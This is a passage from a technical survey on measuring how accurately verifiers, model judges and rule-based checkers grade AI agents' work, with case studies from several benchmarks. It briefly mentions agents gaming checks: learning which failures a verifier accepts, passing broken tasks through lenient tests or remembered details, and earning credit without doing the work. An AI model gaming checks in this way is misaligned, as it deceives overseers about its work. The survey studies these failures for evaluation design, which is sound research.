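| Corrected with Fara-7B's error rates | 15% | 65% |

Correcting each agent's success rate with the verifier's error rates on that agent brings it within a percentage point of the reference. Correcting GPT-5's success rate with the error rates for Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, gives 65%, which is further from the reference than the uncorrected 62%. The verifier accepted GPT-5's failures twice as often as Fara-7B's, possibly because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. The reference is another verifier, so the exact rates are uncertain, but using one agent's error rates to correct another's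 success rate would cause the same problem with human labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates made the comparison much worse. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

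A safer method is to label a random sample of the same agent's attempts by hand. The estimate is the success rate in that sample plus a fraction of the difference between the verifier's acceptance rate on all attempts and its rate on the sample. The fraction shrinks towards zero for a poor verifier, so the estimate relies on the human labels instead of becoming extreme. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds this method more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. In Fiedler's biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting $r$, $f$ and $J$ for each model with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when $J$ is low or differs between models.

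### Abstentions and missing verdicts

The formulas above assume that the verifier always returns a yes or no. VeriCUA can also abstain, and when verifiers are written automatically, one can crash or never get written. Whoever reports the results then has to decide how to count the missing verdicts.

Accuracy on decided cases leaves out attempts that get no verdict, so it can be high even for a verifier that is of little use. Suppose the booking verifier accepts 10 of the 100 successes, rejects 800 of the 900 failures and abstains on the other 190 attempts. Its accuracy on decided cases is 100%, but it has identified only a tenth of the successes.

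Excluding abstentions from accuracy calculations can also reverse a ranking. On AndroidWorld's phone tasks, the version of VeriCUA that could use only the graphical interface was right in 87.9% of the cases it decided, compared with 82.4% for the automatically written scripts, which decided every case. But the interface-only version decided only 45% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 77.0% when abstentions counted as rejections.

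Sun and colleagues count abstentions as rejections in their main results. This suits a system that acts only on acceptances, because an abstention and a rejection then have the same effect. But it also gives the verifier credit for every failure on which it abstains. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA abstained on about 30% of attempts, and the published figures imply that roughly three quarters of those were failures, which count as correct rejections. On OSWorld, a little under half of the attempts on which it abstained were failures. A verifier that abstained on every ScienceBoard attempt would have scored 76.3%, the same as one that rejected every attempt.

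Zhang and colleagues use a harsher rule to test verifiers written by coding agents. Their adjusted kappa, $\kappa^*$, counts each missing verdict as an error by replacing it with the opposite of the reference label. This changed the ranking on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When only judged attempts were counted, verifiers written by the coding agent pi had the highest kappa of the eight systems, 0.671. But they returned no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, which lowered their $\kappa^*$ to 0.048, the sixth highest. Verifiers from Veritas left 7 attempts unjudged and had a $\kappa^*$ of 0.465.

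If abstentions count as rejections, a verifier that abstains on everything would have an ordinary kappa of 0. Its $\kappa^*$ would be negative, because the rule turns each abstention into a wrong verdict. That penalty is reasonable for a tool meant to produce working verifiers. It would be inappropriate for a verifier that abstains because evidence is missing, such as when a refund is still pending, because the verifier could avoid the penalty only by guessing.

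Abstention is sometimes worthwhile even though it discards correct verdicts. In a test on recorded attempts, Sun and colleagues started with 625 failure verdicts, of which 84% were correct. Keeping only those that a longer investigation also judged to be failures raised the share to 93%, but it left 179 verdicts and discarded 358 correct ones. Readers need to know the share of cases decided, the accuracy on those cases, and the result when abstentions are counted the way the system will treat them. The success-rate correction still works if abstentions are counted the same way when measuring $q$, $r$ and $f$.

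### Many criteria, one verdict

Many verifiers judge a list of separate criteria, called a **rubric**, and then combine the results. Small errors add up quickly. The tasks in Sauron's main test have 26 criteria on average, and its published scores imply that it judged about 97% of criteria correctly. If errors were independent, the chance of judging all 26 correctly would be

$$0.97^{26} \approx 0.45$$

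To judge 95% of tasks without any error, the verifier would have to be right on 99.8% of criteria.

A verifier's accuracy per criterion does not determine its accuracy per task, which also depends on how its errors are distributed. Errors are unlikely to be independent, since one misread file can cause several criteria to be misjudged. This clustering helps because the same number of errors affects fewer tasks. If a verifier judges 97% of criteria correctly, the share of tasks judged without error could be anywhere from 22%, if no task had more than one error, to 97%, if every criterion in the affected tasks were misjudged.

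If a verifier requires an attempt to meet every criterion, most errors become false rejections. Sauron accepted about 97.3% of met criteria, so if its errors were independent, it would accept a perfect attempt with 26 criteria only 49% of the time. An attempt with one unmet criterion would pass only if Sauron wrongly accepted that criterion and also accepted the other 25, which would happen about 1.5% of the time. Sanayei and colleagues report a verdict for each criterion and do not combine them this way. VeriCUA does require every mandatory requirement to hold, and Sun and colleagues found that its recall fell as the number of those requirements grew.

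With a points system, one misjudged criterion rarely changes the verdict. Rosset and colleagues compute a process score by dividing the points earned by the points available, and in their human-labelled test they count 0.8 or more as a success. But an attempt can then fail an important criterion and still pass. A booking agent that never issued a refund might still earn enough points for courtesy, correct dates and a clear summary. Rosset and colleagues avoid this by judging separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

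### Matching the errors to the use

No single score can choose between a strict verifier and a lenient one. If $c_A$ is the cost of a false acceptance and $c_R$ the cost of a false rejection, the expected cost per attempt is

$$c_A\,f\,(1-p) + c_R\,(1-r)\,p$$

Rosset and colleagues ran WebJudge, an earlier judge of web agents, first with o4-mini and then with the newer GPT-5.2. The switch lowered the false acceptance rate from 0.22 to 0.07, but it also lowered recall from 0.67 to 0.43. The verifier got worse as measured by kappa, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

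Suppose each version checks the messages that tell customers their refunds have gone out, and the agent gets 950 of 1,000 refunds right. The stricter version would let through 3 or 4 false messages instead of 11, but it would hold back 228 more correct ones. It is the better choice only if letting through a false message does more than about 30 times as much harm as holding back a correct one. That is plausible if a held-back case takes a clerk one minute and a missing refund leads to a complaint and a lost customer. It is much less plausible if a rejection makes the agent issue the refund again. If the agent got only 100 of the 1,000 refunds right, the stricter version would let through 135 fewer false messages and hold back 24 more correct ones. It would then be the better choice unless holding back a correct message did over five times as much harm as letting through a false one.

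A benchmark has different needs, because nobody acts on the individual verdicts, and false positives and false negatives offset each other in the average. The automatic matcher in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which moved the overall rate by only 4 points. If recall and the false acceptance rate are the same for every agent, and the verifier beats chance, the raw scores will rank the agents correctly in the long run, though they will understate the gaps between them. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 led Fara-7B by 16 points under the built-in verifier and by 33 points under the Universal Verifier. A benchmark can therefore tolerate a fairly high error rate if the rate is stable across agents, but a lower rate that varies between agents may do more harm.

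False acceptances harm training most when the agent is still weak. If 10% of attempts succeeded, the booking verifier would reward more failures (72) than successes (69). False rejections waste good attempts, and developers can partly make up for this by running more attempts. But that doesn't help when a verifier rejects every correct solution to a task, because the agent then gets no reward for solving it. Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the known-good solutions on Terminal-Bench. The false acceptance rate may also rise during training as the agent learns which failures the verifier accepts.

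## Where the correct answers for testing a verifier come from

Every error rate in the previous section depends on reference labels, which can be wrong. Researchers get these labels by asking people to read the record, by running a benchmark's official checker, or by building cases whose answers they already know. People overlook failures and disagree about what success means. Official checkers reject good work that takes an unexpected form and accept bad work when the fault is in something they don't check. Built cases may not resemble anything a real agent would do.

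### Labels from human experts

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 records of agents working on websites. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and their 351 tasks came from five benchmarks ranging from online shopping to office software. Six experts who research web agents read the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. For each record, they decided whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop.

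A second expert labelled only GPT-4o's attempts on one of the benchmarks, WebArena. The two experts agreed on whether the attempt succeeded in 89.3% of cases. GPT-4o succeeded in about 42% of its WebArena attempts, so kappa would be roughly 0.78 if both experts judged that share successful. There is no agreement figure for the other 1,200 or so records.

Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges against the experts' labels, and none reached a precision of 70%. The best, GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The worst had a precision of 52.5%. In one case, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only added it to the cart, but a judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The judges were much worse on side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time with each of four combinations of inputs.

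The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker wants exactly "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails. On WebArena, both kinds of automatic verdict put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, and the experts put it well behind:

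| Success rate on WebArena | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

All of these agents and judges are now several generations old. Newer tests have found fewer false acceptances, though precision alone does not show this. Rosset and colleagues report that 27% of the AgentRewardBench records are labeled successes, so the best judge must have accepted about 14% of the failures. The Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failures in its test on 106 attempts. Its precision was still only about 62% because so few of those attempts succeeded. With the same error rates and AgentRewardBench's share of successes, its precision would be about 76%.

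The two sets of records also differ in difficulty. In 707 of the AgentRewardBench records, the agent ran out of steps, and the experts labelled 94% of those attempts as failures. A judge could label most of these attempts correctly just by noticing that the agent ran out of steps.

### When annotators see the verifier's verdict

The 106 attempts belong to CUAVerifierBench, the test set that Rosset and colleagues released with the Universal Verifier. All its records come from one agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled another 140 attempts, using the definitions of success that the researchers had written for the verifier. The verifier's designer spent three weeks revising it and checking versions against these labels, so its agreement with them partly reflects that tuning.

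The 106 external attempts are a more independent test. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase first practised on ten attempts with known answers. Two of them then judged each attempt, and a third broke ties. In the first stage, they saw the task, the agent's record and a list of criteria without scores, and judged the outcome and the process. In the second stage, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed. Even the first stage was not completely blind, because the verifier had generated the criteria.

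Kappa between the verifier and the annotators' outcome labels rose from 0.39 in the first stage to 0.63 in the second. The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. All but one of the changes moved towards the verifier's verdict. The published rates imply that the number of attempts labelled as successes fell from about 30 to about 17.

One explanation is that the verifier found failures that the annotators had missed. In one example an annotator described, the task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had applied the right filters, so the annotator trusted its choice, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car that was still visible in the results. In another task, the agent found the names of a set of maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods but never gave them to the user. Anyone can check these faults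 against the record, so the annotator had a better reason to change the label than deference to the verifier.

The other explanation is anchoring, where people drift towards a verdict because they have seen it. The study had no group that reviewed their labels without seeing the verdict, and no group that saw a deliberately wrong verdict, so we can't tell how many labels would have changed anyway. The direction of the changes does little to separate the two explanations, because the verifier was stricter than the annotators and most disagreements could be resolved only if an annotator switched to failure.

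The attempts that the verifier accepted and the annotators rejected are more informative, but there are very few of them. In the first stage there were about 4, compared with about 19 that the verifier rejected and the annotators accepted. After the second stage, about 6 of those 19 disagreements remained, but there were still about 4 of the other kind. Annotators who simply deferred to the verifier should have changed their judgments in both kinds of case. Disagreements between the annotators also fell slightly, from 22 to 18. Their kappa with each other still dropped from 0.57 to 0.53, because chance agreement rises when successes become rarer.

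The verifier probably found real failures, but the second-stage labels are not independent of it. The published recall of 69% and false acceptance rate of 8%, which the booking example uses, were measured against these labels. Against the first-stage labels, recall was 38% and the false acceptance rate was 5%.

The choice of labels also affects Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The annotators' first-stage kappa with each other on outcomes was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. The claim holds for process labels at either stage.

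### Different definitions of success

Rosset and colleagues also rechecked some of AgentRewardBench's labels. They sampled 30 attempts that had finished within the step limit and been labeled successful, and one expert judged that 8 of them had failed. In one of these, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. The 8 in 30 is a share of accepted attempts, so it corresponds to a precision of 73%, although the paper calls it a false positive rate. With only 30 attempts, the 95% interval for the disputed share is about 14% to 44%.

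A single expert can be wrong, and the two teams also define success differently. Lù and colleagues record side effects separately from success, so an agent that cancels B-417 correctly but also cancels B-418 could count as successful, with a side effect noted. Rosset and colleagues count an unrequested side effect as a failed outcome. But they don't fail an agent for booking the right restaurant table through a different website from the one the user named, unless the user insisted on that website.

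A verifier that applied the second definition perfectly would reject those 8 attempts, and its recall on the sample would be 73% under AgentRewardBench's labels. If its designers then made it more lenient to raise that score, it would start accepting attempts they consider failures.

Breaking a task into specific criteria reduces such disagreements but does not eliminate them. In the main test of Sauron, the verifier built by Sanayei and colleagues, two annotators independently graded every criterion. They agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The researchers then reviewed the 65 of 2,586 criteria on which Sauron differed from the final labels. All but three of these differences were over how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In 34 of the 65 cases, Sauron had failed the agent on the literal wording or on one subclause, while the annotators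 considered the criterion satisfied overall.

### Certifying a benchmark's own checker

Using an official checker's verdicts as labels costs far less than paying experts, but it can make an accurate verifier look poor. Suppose researchers used the rule-based checkers in AgentRewardBench to test a verifier that agreed with the experts on every record. The verifier's precision would equal the checkers' recall, and its recall would equal their precision. Its measured precision would therefore be 55.9%, lower than that of 11 of the 12 model judges when tested against the experts.

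Zhang and colleagues therefore test each official checker before using its verdicts to score the verifiers that Veritas generates. They run the checker on candidates, which are attempts built for this test. For B-417, the reference solution would check the customer's identity, get consent, cancel the booking and refund $120. An empty attempt does nothing and should fail. A near-miss leaves out one step or changes one value slightly, such as refunding $121, and should also fail. An equivalent adds something harmless, such as looking up the booking a second time, and should pass.

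The researchers then apply up to five tests, which they call gates:

| Gate | What has to hold | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The checker accepts the reference solution | The checker or its environment is broken |
| G2 | The checker accepts some candidates and rejects others | The checker gives the same verdict whatever the agent does |
| G3 | If the researchers delete one of the checks, some candidate exposes the deletion | The candidates never put that check to use |
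| G4 | A person resolves every case where the verdict differs from the intended one | The candidate is badly built, or the checker has a flaw |
| G5 | Three runs give the same verdicts | The verdicts are unstable |

On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, 89 of 146 tasks passed. On another 33, the checker rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss. On the remaining 24, the reference solution does not change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, 138 of 140 tasks passed, and the other two failed because their verdicts changed between runs.

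On two benchmarks of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran only G1, G2 and G4. They dropped half of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks because the reference solution failed, produced no verdict or had no working environment. These problems may come from their setup rather than the benchmark's checkers.

G4 was necessary for the remaining Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers made 133 candidates by cutting the reference script short or damaging its output, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. Of these acceptances, 34 were correct because the candidates still met every requirement of the task. In some, the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 candidates broke a requirement that the tests did not cover, and the researchers removed them from the test set. Without the review, they would have had to treat all 44 verdicts as right or all 44 as wrong.

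Zhang and colleagues describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy label. Certification shows that the checker separates the candidates they built, but an agent may fail in a way that none of those candidates represents. If the checker wrongly accepts such an attempt, a stricter verifier that correctly rejects it loses points. The gates also remove the tasks that are hardest to check automatically, so a verifier may score better on the certified tasks than it would on the whole benchmark.

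### Built faults with clean controls

Sanayei and colleagues edited records of a personal-assistant agent to make 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean control from the same run. The verifier judges each version separately against one criterion. The researchers wrote every edit, so they know the right verdict without asking annotators.

The pairs cover 13 families of fault, with 49 pairs in each. To create a missing-action fault, the researchers delete a successful tool call and its result from the record, and the criterion is whether that call took place. For a false claim, they add a sentence to the agent's final message describing an action it never took. The control also gets an added sentence, but about an action the record confirms. In other families, they put a required step after the final reply, add an email nobody requested, or make the final state contradict what the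 agent reported.

The controls prevent a verifier from scoring well by flagging everything, because the main score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, like Youden's J. Autorubric, a judge that by default reads only the agent's response, flagged 51% of the faulty versions and 68% of the clean ones, so its score was −0.17.

Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls, for a score of 0.95. This means its false acceptance rate was about 3% and its false rejection rate was 2%.

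A verifier can score well overall and still do badly on one family of faults. Given the full record, Autorubric scored 0.71 overall but −0.94 on cases where the final state contradicted the agent's report. It could not inspect the state, so in these pairs it flagged nearly every control and almost none of the faults.

Faults that researchers build may be easier to catch than real ones, for several reasons. Each criterion covers the behaviour that the researchers altered, which points the verifier to the fault. The researchers also discarded ambiguous cases. For example, they did not delete a call if a second call with the same arguments could have satisfied the criterion. And they wrote the simulated cheating by hand, whereas an agent in training might discover tricks that work against this particular verifier.

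Sauron's results on real errors were mixed. On TRAIL, a set of 148 records in which people marked 841 errors by real agents, its F1 was 0.53 on the larger part and 0.68 on the smaller. But TRAIL is also harder because its criteria name only a broad type of error and it provides no final state to inspect. On real attempts by the same personal-assistant agent, with specific criteria and human labels, Sauron's error rates were nearly the same as on the built faults. For Sauron, specific criteria may matter more than whether the fault is real.

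A deliberately introduced fault can also have the wrong label. Reviewers rarely agreed that SAGE's ignored user values were failures, and most of the damaged Terminal-Bench candidates that passed were correct. Sanayei and colleagues screened their controls for such problems but took the expected verdict from the design of each edit. Having people judge a sample of the pairs would show how often they agree with those verdicts.

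### What a small test can rule out

The Universal Verifier's false acceptance rate on the 140 internal attempts was about 1%. The published figures imply that about 59 of those attempts were failures, so in any one run the verifier falsely accepted one attempt or none.

One false acceptance in 59 is a rate of 1.7%, but the 95% interval extends to 9.1%. If the true rate were that high, a test on 59 failures would still produce one false acceptance or none about one time in 40. If the true rate were 5%, the test would produce that result about one time in five. For the travel company with 900 failed cancellations, a rate of 1.7% would mean about 15 false messages to customers, and a rate of 9.1% would mean about 82.

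Even a verifier that rejected all 59 failures could have a true miss rate of up to about 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to reject about 370 failures without a mistake. Sauron's fault suite is large enough to place its overall false-alarm rate between about 1% and 3.5%. But each family has only 49 pairs, so a family with no missed faults could still have a true miss rate of up to 7%.

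Running the verifier again on the same attempts does not narrow these intervals. Rosset and colleagues ran theirs three times and report how much the scores varied, which measures the verifier's own randomness but not how it would do on a different sample of attempts. Counting many criteria from the same run helps less than it seems to, because their errors tend to cluster. The 2,586 criteria in Sauron's main test come from only 100 runs, so an interval calculated as if they were all separate trials is too narrow.

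A larger sample also doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose 2 of the 59 cases labeled as failures were really successes. A perfect verifier would accept both, and its measured false acceptance rate would be 3.4%. Researchers can recheck the cases where the verifier and the labels disagree. But if they recheck only those, the verifier's agreement with the labels can only rise, and any error it shares with the annotators stays in the test set. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the verifier and the labels agree, without showing reviewers the verifier's verdict.

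## Rule-based checks of the final state and how they fail

Most of the official checkers in the previous section are rule-based, meaning that a program tests the final state against conditions that someone wrote beforehand. Such a program takes little compute to run, gives the same verdict on the same input every time, and doesn't pass an agent because its closing message is persuasive. However, its verdicts can be wrong if those conditions are wrong or incomplete.

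### How a check reaches its verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores customer-service agents by comparing databases. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle or exchange two other items, whichever saves her more money, and asks for both amounts. The task's author lists the changes a correct agent would make to the database, in this case a single return. Applying them to a fresh copy produces the expected final state. The attempt passes only if the agent's database is identical to the expected one when the conversation ends and the agent's messages contain both amounts, "54.04" and "41.64".

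The agent can word its messages freely and look things up in any order, but the task must have only one correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, she may choose a different card in each run, so correct attempts could leave different databases. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, examined the tasks it rarely solved, and rewrote instructions until they found no ambiguity, though real customers don't follow such careful scripts.

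A check can instead test a few specific conditions. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this in *τ²-Bench* for telephone support, where a check might test only whether the customer's phone has service. They confirm that the conditions first hold after the last step of the reference solution. Checking conditions allows for more than one correct final state, but a condition about service would not reveal that the agent had also changed the customer's plan. Neither kind of check measures how well the agent worked. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single test of the final state leaves out efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

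For code, the check runs tests on the program after the agent has changed it. SWE-bench takes each problem from a bug that developers have already fixed in a public project. The agent sees the bug report and the old code, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, which catches damage to other features. The agent succeeds only if the changed code passes every test.

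To check a document, the program opens the file the agent saved and tests, for example, whether the totals match and the rows are in order. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, uses such checks for desktop jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each job has an average of 27 checkpoints, all applied to the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Where a program can't judge the result, such as whether an edited image looks right, a model answers yes-or-no questions about it, and these answers make up about 12% of the total score.

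### A check for booking B-417

In the style of τ-bench, the check for the travel company's cancellation could look like this:

```
before = database before the agent started
after  = database after the agent stopped

expected = copy of before
in expected, set the status of booking B-417 to "cancelled"
in expected, add one ledger entry:
    refund, booking B-417, $120, customer's card

if after differs from expected (ignoring timestamps and system logs):
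    return FAIL
if no message from the agent to the customer contains "120":
    return FAIL
return PASS
```

This check would catch a missing refund, a refund of $121 or the accidental cancellation of B-418. But suppose somebody other than the customer asks for the cancellation, and the agent cancels the booking without checking the caller's identity or asking for consent. It then refunds $120 to the customer's card and reports the amount. The database is as expected, so the check accepts an attempt that broke two company rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own check, which would pass an agent that issued a return without the customer's confirmation.

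The check can also reject correct work. Suppose the customer paid $95 for the fare and $25 for a bag in two separate charges. The agent checks her identity, gets her consent, cancels the booking and refunds each charge to her card. She gets all her money back, but the attempt fails because the ledger has two new entries and the check requires one.

The company could fix the second problem by requiring the refunds for B-417 to add up to $120. It would still have to compare the rest of the database, or it would miss a change to B-418. Fixing the first problem requires the record. Barres and colleagues allow a check to require particular tool calls, so the company could require a call to the identity-check tool before the cancellation. But if company policy also lets agents confirm identity by sending a code to the customer's phone, that rule would reject agents who used a code instead.

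### Checks that reject correct work

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that the official checkers of five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The agent had completed the task in 16 of the 150 attempts (10.7%). Another 7 failures came from broken tasks, such as a request for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

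The share of valid attempts among the failures varied by benchmark. It was 5 of 23 on WebArena, where the checks compare text, web addresses and page contents, and 8 of 57 on OSWorld, where they inspect the state of the machine. On WorkArena, where they read fields in business records, it was 0 of 24, although the true share could be as high as 14%.

These are shares of rejected attempts, so they affect weak agents' scores more, because weak agents have more attempts rejected. If 10.7% of rejections were wrong and every acceptance was right, an agent with an official success rate of 20% would have a true rate of about 29%, while one with an official rate of 80% would have a true rate of about 82%. Dong and colleagues sampled only rejections, so they can't say how many acceptances were wrong.

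Expert review does not reliably remove these faults. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that had each been checked by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

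In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one problem, the agent must make a code-diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. If the agent solves the problem with a differently named function, the import fails and the solution is marked wrong. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description mentioned only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

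The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. OpenAI chose the problems its model found hardest, so the share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably lower.

Tests that are too strict can also favour a model that has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, use a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. A rising score on such problems may therefore reflect memory rather than better programming.

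OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks did not get this review, so some of them may be broken too.

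Some SWE-bench Pro tests were too lenient. Human reviewers chose this fault more often than any other in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The other main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. It might have submitted incomplete fixes that lenient tests accepted, or guessed or remembered details that the descriptions left out.

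### Checks that miss the most important number

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmatic checkers notice errors inserted on purpose. Working at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, the researchers used coding models to generate 603 checkers for office work, all of which gave full marks to the reference answer. They then corrupted the most important number in the output of 38 tasks from the company's own training data. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 took off between 0.4% and 10.7%.

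The 13 checkers found the error but lost most of its effect in a weighted average. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With 20 equally weighted items, one wrong item leaves a score of 19/20, or 0.95. A financial memo could therefore score 0.95 whether its one error is the wrong headline figure or a badly formatted date. With 250 such items, one wrong item lowers the score by 0.4%.

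The weights can also differ from what the designer intended. In one Scale AI task, the checks scored the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides, so an agent earned credit three times for a single result.

Shi and colleagues recommend adding pass-or-fail conditions, which they call hard gates, for the core facts. The score becomes

$$S_{\text{gated}} = g \cdot S$$

where $g$ is 1 if every core fact is right and 0 otherwise. For B-417, the core facts might be that the booking is cancelled, that refunds of $120 went to the customer's card, and that no other booking changed. A missing refund would then bring the score to 0, however well the agent did on the other items. The average still distinguishes between attempts that get the core facts right, which makes it useful in training.

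A gate would solve the problem for the 13 checkers that found the error, but the other 25 would also need a check for the number they missed. To find such gaps before anyone uses a checker, Shi and colleagues recommend corrupting key values in a correct output and confirming that the score falls. They don't report repeating the test on the 38 tasks with gates in place.

They also compared their checkers with a model judge that graded the same outputs. The two agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. But this comparison leaves out the items the judge failed, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

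### When a pass-or-fail condition is too strict

Any mistake in a gate's condition can cause an attempt to fail. Shi and colleagues criticise two *OSWorld 2.0* tasks for this kind of grading. In the first, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The checker makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A state-of-the-art model scored 0, and two weaker models scored 1. The stronger model may have made a real mistake, so these scores don't prove the checker wrong. But the 0 doesn't show whether the model did most of the job or none of it.

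In the second task, the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, the score drops to zero if the agent reaches the same meeting by a slightly different route, or if there is a minor difference in formatting or a small one in timing. A better check would accept any meeting that meets the user's stated needs.

Two tasks out of 108 are too few to judge the benchmark as a whole. *OSWorld 2.0* normally gives partial credit and reports a strict pass rate alongside the partial score. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the paper, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. The benchmark's developers also tried to catch cases where the grading wrongly gave or denied credit. Two people independently completed each task, coding agents wrote tests to see whether credit could be earned without doing the work, and the developers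 examined attempts by several leading models. In one example of the loopholes they looked for, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that looked only at the waypoints would also give credit for a driving route.

### Having a model write the checks

In Veritas, Zhang and colleagues have a coding agent write a program to check each task before anyone has attempted the task. The agent sees the task and the initial state of the environment, but no reference solution, official tests or attempts, so it cannot test its program on examples of good and bad work.

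Veritas adds three kinds of instruction to help with this. The first is an **evidence header**, which lists what the check will be able to read. For the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, it lists the conversation and the state of the database before and after. Terminal-Bench checks can read only the files that remain at the end. Without the header, the coding agent may write checks that depend on things it can see while writing them but that the finished check can't read.

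The second is a **library of domain rules**, with 19,603 entries on finance, law, airlines and banking. The rules cover obligations that the task doesn't state, such as confirming a refund with the customer first. The coding agent searches the library like a set of folders and uses only the rules that fit the task. Because most of the rules concern what an agent said or did, it consults the library only when the check will have access to the record.

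The third is a set of nine **authoring principles**. An attempt that does nothing must fail, and a correct attempt must pass even if it takes an unexpected form. Each comparison should be as loose as possible while still separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. For B-417, this would favour checking the total of the refunds over requiring one exact ledger entry. The principles also require the coding agent to always deliver a program and confirm that it loads.

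An automatic probe then tests the program. If the program crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial state, the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite it. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the probe. On τ²-bench, the probe checks only that the file exists and loads, so a program with badly chosen conditions would pass.

### How well the generated checks work

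Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven other harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. All eight used the same model, GLM-5.2, and had the same chance to repair a failed program. The scores below are kappas for agreement with the official verdicts, with each missing verdict counted as an error:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of the other seven | Worst of the other seven |
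|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 | 0.164 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 | −0.043 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 | −0.201 |

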